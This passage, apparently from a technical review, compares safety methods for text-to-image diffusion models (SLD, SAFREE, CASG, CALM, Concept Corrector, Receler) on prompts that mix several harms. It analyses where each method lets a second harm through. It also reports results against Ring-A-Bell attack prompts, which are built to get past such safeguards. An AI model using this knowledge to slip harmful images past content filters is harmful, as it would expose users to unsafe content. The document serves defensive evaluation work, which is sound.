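A filter could safely remove many directions if harmless meanings lay elsewhere. To check this, Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which draws a single flat boundary through the embedding space, to separate unsafe terms from general benign ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it hadn't seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general benign terms. But it also flagged 27.0%, or roughly 40, of the 150 terms on the lists about combat sports, medicine, history and other subjects close to harm.

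The 94.5% result suggests that the unsafe categories have something in common. A linear classifier scores every term along one direction, and that direction separates most of these unsafe terms from words like "mountain" and "coffee mug". But the classifier was presumably trained on other terms from all seven categories, which is easier than recognising a new kind of harm. Detecting unsafe content is also easier than removing it, because a violent term's representation could lose its component along the classifier's direction and still contain everything the generator needs to draw the violence.

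The false positives are more useful evidence, despite some noise in the lists. "Bleeding" is on both the self-harm and emergency medicine lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking-images and butchery lists, so the classifier must get each word wrong on one of its lists. "Doctor", "nurse" and "cooking" are each on a general benign list and on one of the lists close to harm, which should narrow the gap between those two groups. A few duplicates can't explain the difference between 27.0% and 3.4%. But the lists contain only isolated words and short phrases, and a full prompt about a first-aid class would provide context that "bleeding" alone doesn't, so the 27.0% is not an estimate of how often a filter would misjudge real prompts.

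A correction can also do little damage to a term that lies near the boundary. Park and colleagues measured the damage by removing a pooled unsafe subspace from the embeddings and comparing each term before and after. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions and the share of the term's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary that stayed among the nearest ten, giving closer neighbours more weight. For instance, "surgery" would score 0.7 on the second measure if it kept seven of ten equally close neighbours.

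The unsafe terms changed most, as intended, but the harmless terms close to harm changed more than the general benign terms. When Park and colleagues removed more directions, the terms close to harm lost more of their meaning, and the general benign terms began to lose some too. They argue that a filter removing one fixed region from every prompt can improve its coverage only by damaging more harmless meaning. Their proposed method, CALM, chooses its corrections for each prompt instead.

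The same pattern appeared in T5, a text encoder trained on text alone, and in a larger CLIP-style encoder from the OpenCLIP project, which the image generator SDXL uses. In both, the projection disturbed unsafe terms most and benign terms less, although T5 preserved less meaning overall. The trade-off is therefore unlikely to be specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Park and colleagues also report that their main trends held when they varied the word lists, but short lists from a language model are a narrow sample of what people type into an image generator.

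### The same trade-off in refusals

Image services that block harmful requests can also block harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems with up to 1,800 harmless prompts that sound harmful, including one for a Minecraft tutorial about destroying infrastructure with fireworks. The average refusal rate ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for the web version of DALL-E 3. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts related to violence. These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused.

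Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems identically. This is much like the trade-off Park and colleagues describe, but it comes from prompt classifiers and image checkers, which don't remove directions from an embedding.

There were exceptions to the trade-off between safety and false alarms. When Cheng and colleagues used DALL-E 3 through its API, it refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 67.4% of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1-Pro did worse on both measures, refusing 35.9% of the harmless prompts and responding safely to 62.2% of the harmful ones. A better filter can therefore both improve safety and reduce false alarms. The geometric argument limits what one fixed region can do, but a filter that takes more account of the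 prompt may not have that limit.

### What this means for a mixed-harm prompt

Park and colleagues' geometric tests compare lists of single terms and don't include mixed-harm prompts. Their results still suggest that a text-space safeguard would have to remove two sets of directions to correct a prompt for both injury and sexual content. If the violent and sexual categories are as separate as the average pair, removing only the sexual directions would leave nearly all of the violence in the embedding.

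How much removing these directions would damage the rest of a prompt depends on what other meanings lie in them. If each category takes up roughly 22 directions and a harmless meaning is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, removing one category would take away about 3% of that meaning's squared length, and removing two would take away about 6%. Removing 187 directions to cover all seven categories would take away about 24%. Real meanings aren't spread evenly, and a harmless detail related to surgery or boxing would probably lose more. But removing only the two harms in a mixed prompt should take away far less than removing all seven categories every time.

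The low overlap also gives some reason to doubt Xiang and colleagues' suggestion that the categories oppose each other. A subspace has no positive or negative direction, so two categories that pushed in exactly opposite directions would count as overlapping completely. Near-perpendicular categories fit better with a correction that becomes too weak when it has to cover every category. The evidence is only indirect, because Park and colleagues subtracted the category averages and studied the text encoder, not the noise predictions that SLD uses. They suggest studying the image network's internal representations next.

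*InGuard* (2026), a set of safeguards from Alibaba, removes more directions when a prompt contains more kinds of harm. A classifier grades each prompt for pornography, gore and certain copyrighted characters. If a prompt needs correcting, the program projects the words that seem most responsible away from 13 related concepts for pornography or 11 for gore. When a prompt contains both, it merges the two groups and removes up to 24 directions. It leaves out concepts for risks the classifier didn't detect, to avoid needless changes to the picture.

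Merging the groups determines which directions to remove, but the program also needs a threshold for how readily to edit each word. The best threshold can differ between pornography and gore, but *InGuard* uses only one per prompt. If the classifier detects any pornography, the program uses the pornography threshold, even when the gore is more severe. The designers describe this as a fixed rule and don't claim it is the best way to resolve conflicts between categories.

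## What happens when a safeguard acts only on the dominant harm?

Xiang and colleagues propose Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG) to restore the protection that SLD and SAFREE lose when they cover all seven categories at once. CASG keeps every category available but acts on only one at a time. It picks the dominant category, the one that scores closest to the prompt or to the picture as it forms. When a prompt mixes injury and sexual content, CASG therefore makes no separate correction for one harm while it corrects the other.

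CASG needs no retraining. It is an add-on with two versions, one for SLD and one for SAFREE.

### How CASG chooses a category

At every step, the SLD version makes a separate noise prediction for each category, using only that category's keywords. It then subtracts the prediction made without any text, and does the same for the user's prompt:

$$g_i = \epsilon(z_t, c_{h_i}) - \epsilon(z_t), \qquad g_p = \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

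Here $c_{h_i}$ is the text embedding of the keywords for category $h_i$. The vector $g_p$ is the difference that the prompt makes, as in classifier-free guidance, and $g_i$ is the difference that a request for category $h_i$ would make. CASG compares their directions and selects the category with the largest cosine:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad h^* = h_{\arg\max_i \cos\theta_i}$$

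The method then runs an ordinary SLD step with the keywords for $h^*$ instead of the full list. SLD's threshold, safety scale and momentum stay the same.

The rule has no minimum score, so CASG always corrects for some category of harm. On a prompt for a bowl of fruit, the highest of the seven cosines might be 0.03, and SLD's maximum setting would still subtract nearly everything the network predicts for that category.

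The cosine doesn't measure severity either. CASG computes it over the whole latent, which favours whatever fills most of the picture. Suppose the prompt's guidance matches the sexual direction in 80 of every 100 numbers and the violent direction in the other 20, all the numbers are equally large, and each direction is unrelated to the guidance elsewhere. The cosines are then 0.8 and 0.2, however severe the violence is. Although SLD's weight can vary across the picture, CASG chooses one category for the whole picture, so it can't correct for violence in one corner and nudity everywhere else in the same step.

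### A prompt with two nearly equal harms

In an invented example, the prompt for a badly wounded person in a sexual scene has, at some step, a cosine of 0.41 for sexual content, 0.39 for violence and lower values for everything else. The two angles differ by only about one degree, but CASG selects sexual content and does nothing about violence.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every guidance vector have length 1 and let the categories be perpendicular to one another. The prompt's guidance then has a component of 0.41 toward sexual content and 0.39 toward violence. SLD's maximum setting subtracts nearly all of the selected category's guidance. Leaving momentum aside, the possible results are as follows, where a positive number moves the picture toward a harm and a negative number moves it away:

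| Correction | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Sexual content only | −0.59 | 0.39 |
| Violence only | 0.41 | −0.61 |
| Average of those two directions | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Average of all seven directions | 0.27 | 0.25 |

When the safeguard selects sexual content as the dominant harm, it leaves the violent component unchanged, and the guidance scale still multiplies that component by 7.5.

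The choice may change at the next step, because the latent has changed and the network makes new predictions. If the sexual cosine falls to 0.35 and the violent one rises to 0.40, CASG selects violence, and the components become 0.35 and −0.60. Over the two steps, the components sum to −0.24 for sexual content and −0.21 for violence, so the picture has moved away from both harms.

Per step, that is −0.12 and about −0.11, nearly the same as the result of averaging the two directions. Regular alternation therefore brings back some of the dilution that Xiang and colleagues wanted to avoid. It is still much better than averaging all seven directions, which leaves both components positive in this example.

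But CASG may not alternate between categories. The prompt guides every step toward sexual content, so that category could stay dominant to the end, and CASG would never correct for violence specifically. CASG could also switch too late. SLD's maximum setting has no warm-up, so CASG makes its first choices while the latent is almost pure noise, and those early steps strongly influence the composition.

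SLD's momentum makes switching more useful than the two-step example suggests. Schramowski and colleagues define it as a running average of past corrections,

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_t,$$

and SLD adds $s_m \nu_t$ to the correction at each step. At the maximum setting, $\beta$ is 0.7 and $s_m$ is 0.5. If CASG selects sexual content many times in a row and each step contributes a correction of 1 in the same direction, the total correction approaches 2. After a switch to violence, the sexual correction is still 1.0 at the first step, 0.85 at the second and 0.72 at the third, and it takes a little over four steps to halve. Two harms that take turns can therefore both remain under correction. A harm that CASG never selects has no momentum to benefit from.

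A rule that selects only one category works worst when the top scores are nearly tied. If the cosines had been 0.41 and 0.05, ignoring violence would have mattered little, because the prompt would hardly have been moving the picture toward it. Close scores also make the choice unstable. Different starting noise or one changed word could shift a cosine by 0.03 and reverse the choice, so the same prompt might produce one picture with the wound and another with the nudity.

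An unselected harm may still shrink if the categories aren't perpendicular. In experiments with single-harm prompts, SLD's sexual keywords helped a good deal on violent prompts, but its violence keywords did little on sexual prompts. If mixed prompts follow the same pattern, selecting sexual content would leave less of the other harm behind than selecting violence would.

There is a little direct evidence of such side effects. Xiang and colleagues plotted the seven cosines during generation for a sexual prompt. The cosines fell slightly with plain SLD. With CASG they fell substantially for every category, including those that had little to do with the prompt. That is encouraging, but the prompt wasn't a deliberate mixture of harms. Xiang and colleagues don't report how often the dominant category changes during generation, the top two scores are close, or CASG selects the category that a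 prompt belongs to.

### The text-space version chooses only once

For SAFREE, CASG removes each category's subspace from the prompt embedding $p$ in turn and selects the category that leaves the smallest remainder, or residual:

$$p_{h_i}^{\perp} = (I - P_{h_i})\,p, \qquad h^* = h_{\arg\min_i \|p_{h_i}^{\perp}\|}$$

A small residual means much of the prompt lies inside that category's subspace. If an embedding of length 1 has a component of length 0.41 in the sexual subspace and 0.39 in the violent one, the residuals are $\sqrt{1 - 0.41^2} \approx 0.912$ and $\sqrt{1 - 0.39^2} \approx 0.921$. CASG selects the sexual category, which has the smaller residual, and SAFREE then runs as usual with only that category's subspace.

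This formula doesn't depend on the denoising step, and the prompt embedding doesn't change, so the same category is selected at every step and the second-ranked one never is. Xiang and colleagues present adaptation to the changing image as a main advantage of CASG, but only the SLD version adapts this way. Park and colleagues measured low overlap between categories, which suggests that the SAFREE version would leave the unselected harm in the prompt almost intact.

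Because extra concepts enlarge a subspace, the rule also favours categories with long keyword lists in a close contest.

### Results on four prompt collections

Xiang and colleagues tested CASG on I2P and three other collections. They took 3,443 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, in seven categories including pornography, gore and public figures. They also took 904 prompts written by users from Unsafe Diffusion and 1,000 written by language models from CoProV2. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SLD's usual 20 keywords, and ran NudeNet and Q16 on every image.

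| Safeguard | I2P (%) | T2VSafetyBench (%) | Unsafe Diffusion (%) | CoProV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SLD | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| CASG+SLD | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| CASG+SAFREE | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

CASG improved SLD on all four collections, with the largest gain, 15.4 percentage points, on T2VSafetyBench. That fits the earlier experiments, in which SLD's full list performed especially badly on sexual prompts from the same collection. CASG also did better than SafetyDPO, a version of the model fine-tuned for safety, which left between 4.2% and 24.0% of images harmful.

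The gain on I2P was only 2.5 points, but it could not have been much larger if the detectors wrongly flag roughly 9% of images there, as Schramowski and colleagues estimated. The false-alarm rate must be lower on CoProV2, where the detectors flagged only 3.9% of CASG's images.

CASG reduced SAFREE's harmful rate by 5% to 28% in relative terms, compared with 20% to 61% for SLD. One reason may be that SAFREE's choice of category never changes. SAFREE may also be too weak to make full use of the right category, since it left about a third of images harmful on sexual prompts even when it was given only the sexual concepts. In tests by Park and colleagues, who propose a competing method, SAFREE did much worse with CASG than without it on prompts designed to produce nudity.

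When Xiang and colleagues raised the guidance scale from 7.5 to 10, which makes the model follow the prompt more closely, both versions still helped on every collection. But CASG+SLD became somewhat less effective, and its rate on Unsafe Diffusion rose from 9.8% to 14.5%.

The I2P results also differ greatly by category. Xiang and colleagues give the rates with CASG and the relative reductions, from which the rates for plain SLD follow:

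| I2P category | SLD, calculated (%) | CASG+SLD (%) | Relative reduction, SLD (%) | Relative reduction, SAFREE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 15.7 | 6.1 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| Illegal activity | 9.4 | 6.9 | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| Self-harm | 7.9 | 6.4 | 19.0 | 10.3 |
| Hate | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.9 | 5.5 |
| Violence | 19.6 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Shocking images | 17.6 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Harassment | 10.2 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

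With SLD, results on sexual content improved by 9.6 points, and no other category improved by more than 3. Xiang and colleagues suggest that harassment barely improved because its direction was already close to that of the full list. This is plausible, and the large gain on sexual content could have a similar explanation, since SLD's list has few sexual terms.

None of these results separates prompts by the number of harms they contain. The collections may well include mixed-harm prompts, and a picture counts as a failure if a second harm remains and a detector flags it. But an average can hide many of these failures. Suppose 3% of the T2VSafetyBench prompts were mixed, and that CASG failed on all of them while plain SLD succeeded on all of them. Those prompts would add 3 percentage points to CASG's failure rate and none to SLD's, yet CASG could still show a large overall improvement. Researchers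 could check this roughly with I2P, because its prompts can have more than one category label.

### How much of the gain depends on the keywords?

Xiang and colleagues repeated the T2VSafetyBench test with three other keyword lists: synonyms of the original keywords, more abstract terms, and more detailed terms.

| Keywords | SLD (%) | CASG+SLD (%) | SAFREE (%) | CASG+SAFREE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
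| Default | 25.2 | 9.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Synonyms | 14.8 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 32.3 |
| Abstract | 26.9 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 |
| Detailed | 19.1 | 7.9 | 41.1 | 36.8 |

CASG helped in all eight comparisons, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular keyword list, though its size varies with the list. Synonyms alone, without CASG, lowered SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 14.8%. That is about two thirds of the headline 15.4-point reduction that CASG achieved with the default keywords, and the synonyms add no computing time. Once SLD had the synonyms, adding CASG lowered the rate by only another 4.2 points. The headline figure therefore comes from a list that suits plain SLD rather badly.

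CASG's results also depend on the keywords. With the abstract list, it left 18.9% of images harmful, more than plain SLD did with the synonyms. A vague list could hurt CASG both by making the cosines less informative and by weakening the correction.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing well at each step. CASG selects a category, but it also gives SLD a much shorter text to steer against. In the earlier tests, using the sexual keywords for every prompt already did much better on average than using the full list. A fixed or random choice of category would have been a useful control. In the closest comparison, GPT-4o chose a single category for each whole prompt, and 12.3% of images on T2VSafetyBench were still harmful. Most of the gain on that collection therefore didn't require a new choice at every step.

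### Image quality and time

Xiang and colleagues tested the effect on harmless pictures by generating images from 1,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used the CLIP score to measure how well a picture matches its caption, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) to compare the general appearance of two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more similar.

SLD's maximum setting makes pictures match their captions less well, but adding CASG doesn't seem to make the pictures any worse. The CLIP score was 31.4 with no safeguard, 29.2 with SLD and 29.4 with CASG+SLD, while FID was 52.1 with SLD and 52.0 with CASG+SLD. CASG slightly worsened SAFREE's results, raising FID from 43.8 to 46.3 and lowering the CLIP score from 30.5 to 30.4.

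These results make CASG's lack of a minimum score less worrying, at least for captions about subjects such as giraffes and park benches. They don't cover harmless prompts about surgery or boxing, where the highest cosine might be large and the correction might remove something the user legitimately wanted. Xiang and colleagues accept that CASG can change the picture considerably when the prompt is harmful, but argue that providers usually put safety ahead of fidelity to a malicious request.

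CASG adds much more time to SLD than to SAFREE. On one H100 graphics processor, SAFREE took 3.9 seconds per image without CASG and 3.98 with it, because comparing residuals takes only a few matrix operations. SLD took 4.0 seconds without CASG, 5.0 with it for two categories and about 10.3 for seven, or roughly one extra second per category. Plain SLD makes three noise predictions at each step, while SLD with CASG makes one for the prompt, one without text and one for every category, or nine with the usual seven categories. Xiang and colleagues call the overhead minimal, which is fair for SAFREE, but SLD with seven categories takes more than two and a half times as long per image. If the trend continued, a service with 20 categories would need about 24 seconds per image.

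### One strong correction or several weaker ones?

The argument for correcting a single category is that SLD performs much worse on sexual prompts when given the full list of harm categories than when given only the matching one. A coherent, full-strength correction can remove a harm that a diluted one leaves in place. Even when a prompt mixes nudity and gore, removing the nudity completely may be better than slightly weakening both, and CASG may correct the gore at a later step.

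The case against it is that one surviving harm is enough to make the picture unsafe, however completely CASG removes the other.

The evidence favours CASG over the full list when a prompt has one clear harm. Its algorithm gives good reason to expect failures when two harms have similar scores, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

Dilution comes from averaging the two categories, not from using two. In the example with cosines of 0.41 and 0.39, subtracting both directions in full would give −0.59 and −0.61, with no dilution. If the two directions pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.3 between them, each push would keep 70% of its strength. However, subtracting both in full would change the picture more, by about 1.4 times as much as a single correction when the directions are perpendicular. CASG+SLD already computes all seven directions at every step and then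 discards six, so correcting the top two wouldn't require any more noise predictions.

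## Can a safeguard correct several harms in one prompt?

CALM, the method Park and colleagues propose, can correct up to three categories of harm at once. For the wounded person in a sexual scene, it can act on the injury and the sexual content in the same step, which CASG never does. It needs no retraining. It edits the prompt's text embedding before generation and adjusts the noise predictions during the early steps.

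### How CALM decides which harms to correct

CALM starts from lists of 30 harmful terms per category, each with a harmless counterpart. "Combat" is paired with "competition", for example, and "massacre" with "large gathering". Park and colleagues, who call these terms anchors, had ChatGPT write the lists and used them without selecting or correcting anything.

CALM compares the embedding of the whole prompt, $x$, with both anchors in each pair. If $u_i$ is the harmful anchor and $b_i$ the harmless one, the margin is

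$$m_i = \cos(x, u_i) - \cos(x, b_i).$$

A positive margin means that the prompt is closer to the harmful anchor. CALM combines a category's 30 margins into one score,

$$s_c = \gamma \log\Big(\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} e^{m_i/\gamma}\Big), \qquad \gamma = 0.1,$$

which lies somewhere between the average margin and the largest one. It then routes the prompt to the three highest-scoring categories, as long as their scores are above zero. If no score is above zero, CALM changes nothing, so a prompt for a bowl of fruit can pass untouched. CASG would always pick some harm to correct.

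Near-ties also matter less. When sexual content scores 0.41 and violence 0.39, CASG drops the violence, but CALM would keep both.

CALM can still miss a harm, because the score is often closer to the average margin than to the largest. If a prompt has a margin of 0.2 for one violent anchor and −0.05 for each of the other 29, the score is about −0.018, and CALM makes no correction for violence despite the one strong match.

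### One edit for several harms

For each category, CALM averages the differences between the harmful anchors and their partners and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $q_c$ that points from the harmless terms toward the harmful ones. (The average is the same however the terms are paired, so the pairing affects only the routing. That's just as well, because if the printed order gives the pairs, "naked" goes with "biology" and "sensual" with "casual outfit", as if one list had slipped by a line.)

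Each direction divides the embedding space into a safe side and a harmful side. A token $h$ is on the harmful side when $q_c \cdot h$ is above zero, or slightly below it, since CALM adds a margin $m$ equal to 5% of the token's length. CALM leaves a token alone if it is on the safe side for every routed category. Otherwise, it replaces the token with the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints the token violates:

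$$h^* = \arg\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_c \cdot z + m \le 0 \ \text{ for each violated category } c.$$

In a simplified example, an embedding has only three numbers. The direction for violence is (1, 0, 0), the direction for sexual content is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third number describes something harmless, such as the setting. With a margin of zero, the token (1, 0.4, 2) violates the violence constraint by 1 and the sexual-content constraint by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92.

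| Correction | Resulting token | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violence only | (0, 0.4, 2) | 0.32 for sexual content |
| Sexual content only | (0.448, −0.336, 2) | 0.448 for violence |
| Both together | (0, 0, 2) | None |

The joint solution leaves the 2 unchanged, which preserves the setting. Correcting first for violence and then for sexual content would also satisfy both constraints, but it would move the token by 1.22 instead of 1.08.

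This edit avoids dilution because each constraint must hold in full, however many there are, but adding a constraint makes the change to the token larger. The edit also changes the token less than removing a subspace, as SAFREE does. A token such as (−1, 0, 2) is already on the safe side for both harms, so CALM would leave it unchanged, whereas a projection would set the −1 to 0.

However, CALM's edit can create a new violation, because it enforces only the constraints that a token violated before the edit. Suppose the direction for sexual content were (−0.6, 0.8, 0), pointing partly away from violence, and the token were (1, 0.5, 2). The token violates only the violence constraint, so CALM moves it to (0, 0.5, 2), which violates the sexual constraint by 0.4. This is a small example of the harmful conflict that Xiang and colleagues describe. Enforcing every routed constraint would prevent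 it. The low overlap that Park and colleagues measured between categories doesn't show that such cases are rare, because they subtracted each category's average first, and CALM builds its directions from those averages.

### The correction during generation

Even with an edited prompt, harmful content can emerge as the picture forms. During the first 30% of the steps, CALM therefore makes two more noise predictions for each routed category, one from the harmful anchors and one from their harmless partners. The difference between them, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\bar{g}_c$. If $r$ is the difference that the edited prompt makes to the noise prediction, CALM adds

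$$\Delta r = -3\sum_c w_c\,\max(\bar{g}_c \cdot r,\, 0)\;\bar{g}_c$$

to it, separately at each location in the latent. The maximum ensures that CALM only subtracts movement toward a harm. A cap keeps the correction from growing larger than $r$ itself.

The weights $w_c$ add up to 1, so this part of CALM divides its strength among the categories. The division is nearly equal because the weights depend on small scores. For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.05 give weights of about 0.51 and 0.49. The correction for each harm weakens with every added category, but the factor of 3 means it can still cancel three harms, provided the cap doesn't limit it. If the directions are perpendicular, the weights are equal and $r$ has a component of 1 toward each harm, then each component ends at 1 − 3 = −2 with one routed category, −0.5 with two and 0 with three.

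Unlike CASG, CALM works location by location, so it can correct for violence in one corner of the picture and nudity in another during the same step. The disadvantage is that Stable Diffusion 1.4's latent has only four numbers at each location, which leaves far less room to keep the directions for different harms separate than a text embedding of 768 numbers does.

CALM makes the extra predictions only in the early steps and only for routed categories, which limits the time they add. It took 7.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 with no safeguard, and was about as fast as SAFREE.

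### Results across several kinds of harm

The 379 I2P prompts come closest to testing CALM on mixed-harm prompts, because some involve several harms. Qwen3-VL, the model that judged the pictures, counted even weak or implied signs of a harm. The mean unsafe rate was 37.8% with no safeguard and 15.9% with CALM, the lowest of the methods tested.

If each category's rate covers all 379 pictures, a mean rate of 37.8% over seven categories is about 2.6 harms per picture, and a mean rate of 15.9% is about 1.1. Some of these are double counts, since the same wound can count as both violent and shocking.

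The mean also doesn't show how many pictures ended up free of harm. Suppose 100 pictures each contain injury and nudity. A safeguard that removes only the nudity from all of them halves the mean but leaves all 100 unsafe. A safeguard that removes both harms from 50 pictures also halves the mean but leaves only 50 unsafe. The share of pictures with no harm at all would be more useful than the mean for mixed-harm prompts.

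Park and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a second judge, Gemma 3. CALM still had the lowest mean, but SLD combined with Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), an add-on that relies on reference images, did about as well. The combination degraded harmless pictures more than CALM did. Its FID on COCO captions was 36.4, compared with 24.7 for CALM and 24.5 for the unprotected model.

The evaluation also used ViSU, a dataset with 20 harm categories, and each method generated 10 pictures per category. The unsafe rate was 32.0% with no safeguard, 20.5% with SAFREE, 18.0% with SLD, 11.5% with CALM and 9.0% with Safe-CLIP, a fine-tuned text encoder. Safe-CLIP had an advantage because its developers trained it on other prompts from ViSU, and its lead over CALM is only five pictures out of 200. CALM's anchors cover only the seven I2P categories, so its rate is a good result for harms outside its lists.

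An ablation, in which researchers change one component at a time, gives some idea of what matters in CALM. Park and colleagues ran it three times on 30 prompts and checked the pictures with a nudity detector:

| Version of CALM | Harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One pooled subspace for every prompt | 45.6 |
| No text edit | 28.9 |
| No correction during generation | 10.0 |
| Up to seven categories per prompt | 6.7 |
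| Full method, up to three categories | 6.7 |

Most of the safeguard's effect comes from the text edit. Letting the safeguard correct for all seven categories of harm left the harmful rate unchanged, while a related toxicity score rose from 12.3% to 13.4% and pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. Park and colleagues take this as a reason to limit the number of categories, but the toxicity score varied by several points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. I think the result is mildly encouraging for correcting many harms at once.

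SLD with all seven categories did far worse on sexual prompts than SLD with one. CALM may avoid that loss because its text edit doesn't average the categories, and because it corrects for a category only when that category's score is positive.

CALM also seems less sensitive to wording than SLD. On one set of attack prompts, its harmful rate was 7.6% with the original anchors from ChatGPT, 3.8% with anchors from Gemini, and 1.0% with anchors from Qwen3-8B. On two other sets, the Gemini list did best, with rates of 9.4% and 12.2%, compared with 17.6% and 18.2% for the original.

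### CALM against CASG

Those attack prompts come from Ring-A-Bell, a method that searches for prompts that make a safeguarded model produce what it should avoid, in this case nudity. Park and colleagues used them to compare CALM with CASG:

| Safeguard | Harmful rate on Ring-A-Bell (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.7 |
| SLD | 64.6 |
| SLD+CASG | 48.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 |
| SAFREE+CASG | 72.2 |
| SAFREE+SGF | 7.6 |
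| CALM | 7.6 |

The rates are consistent with a set of 79 prompts, on which CALM would have failed 6 times, SLD+CASG 38 times and SAFREE+CASG 57 times. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance. But developers of a competing method ran this comparison, and the SAFREE+CASG result is strange because CASG undid nearly all of SAFREE's protection, whereas Xiang and colleagues found that it improved SAFREE on all four of their prompt collections.

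One possible reason is that CASG selected the wrong category. Machine-optimised prompts don't read like ordinary sentences, and their embeddings might resemble another category more than sexual content. In Xiang and colleagues' own tests, SAFREE didn't help with sexual prompts when it had only the hate concepts.

If so, CALM's advantage may have little to do with correcting several harms. Keeping three categories helps even when a prompt contains a single harm, because only one of the three has to be right. CALM also differs from CASG in its harmless anchors and its two-stage correction. Testing CALM with a limit of one category would have separated these explanations, but the ablation only raised the limit.

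The comparison also can't show whether a second harm survived, because Park and colleagues scored it with NudeNet. NudeNet detects only nudity, so an image of a clothed but still wounded person would count as a success.

### Checking the picture partway through

CALM and the SAFREE version of CASG use the prompt to choose their categories. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the unfinished image instead. At any step, the program can subtract all the predicted noise at once to get a rough preview of the final image. After 10 and 30 of the 50 steps, Concept Corrector runs this preview through a vision-language model, which outputs a separate yes or no for each item on a list of unwanted things, so the method can detect both injury and nudity in the same image.

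When a check finds an unwanted concept, Concept Corrector steers the remaining steps toward a written replacement, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity. After the first check, it changes only the parts of the picture that match the unwanted concept. After the second, it changes the whole picture because few steps remain.

Meng and colleagues also tried ordinary negative guidance, which pushes the noise prediction away from a list of words. It reduced the rate of nude images from 61.5% to 18.5% when they used it from the start, but only to 48.5% when they waited until a check had found nudity. This is a problem for CASG, which may correct for one harm during the early steps and switch to the other only after it has formed. The experiment covers only nudity, but it suggests that a late switch could do much less than an early one.

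To test several concepts together, Meng and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 prompts, each with at least two of six target concepts, and generated two pictures per prompt. Of the prompts, 28 contained two targets, 46 contained three, 19 four and 7 five.

| Target | No safeguard (%) | SLD (%) | SAFREE (%) | Concept Corrector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Shock | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
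| Bird | 38.0 | 7.0 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| Couch | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Van Gogh style | 47.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 0.5 |
| Monet style | 27.0 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

Concept Corrector did best on everything except shock. This is good evidence that a safeguard can remove several things from one picture, but of the things tested, only nudity and shock are harms. Nudity appears in 55 prompts and shock in 41, so between 0 and 41 prompts could combine them. Many of the other prompts presumably ask for something harmless, such as a bird on a couch in the style of Monet.

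The weak result on shock comes from very few pictures. Out of 200, the detector flagged 8 as shocking with no safeguard, 7 with Concept Corrector, 5 with SAFREE and 4 with SLD. Those numbers are too small to rank the methods. They are also lower than the prompts would suggest. 41 prompts asked for something shocking, which makes 82 pictures, yet the detector flagged only 8 pictures even without a safeguard. A model may omit some of what it is asked for when a prompt mixes several harms, which would make a safeguard tested on that prompt look better than it is.

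Shock was difficult for Concept Corrector even in prompts that did not deliberately mix harms. On I2P prompts that Meng and colleagues chose for strongly producing each harm, the method reduced nudity from 61.5% to 4.0% but shock only from 95.0% to 37.0%. That shock rate was still somewhat lower than with SLD (42.0%) or SAFREE (43.5%). "Shock" is less definite than nudity and could mean blood, a distorted face or many other things. Replacing the vision-language model with specialised detectors lowered the shock rate to 24.5%, but the same detectors also scored the pictures, which favours the method.

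Meng and colleagues included models with edited weights in this selected-prompt test, but not in the test with several targets. MACE, the edited model that did best on shock, still produced it 48.5% of the time. RECE, another weight-editing method, reduced nudity to 2.0% but left shock at 67.5%. The task was also easier for the edited models, because each had to erase only one concept, while Concept Corrector, SLD and SAFREE had to cover all six.

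### Combining safeguards trained separately

To build protection against several harms into a model, a developer can train a separate component for each harm and then combine them. An early example is Receler (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which adds a small network called an eraser after each layer where the prompt influences the picture. An eraser has 0.37% as many parameters as the image network. To erase several concepts, Huang and colleagues run the separately trained erasers side by side and average their outputs.

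Averaging the erasers' outputs would weaken each correction. Huang and colleagues train each eraser to do little where its concept is absent, so on a prompt with one harm, seven erasers would produce one useful correction and six outputs near zero. The average would keep about a seventh of the useful correction. On a prompt with two harms, each correction would also be reduced to about a seventh of its strength. Adding the outputs would avoid this, and so would switching on only the relevant erasers, which the design allows. Huang and colleagues show a few example pictures of combined erasure but no measurements, so the size of the loss is unknown.

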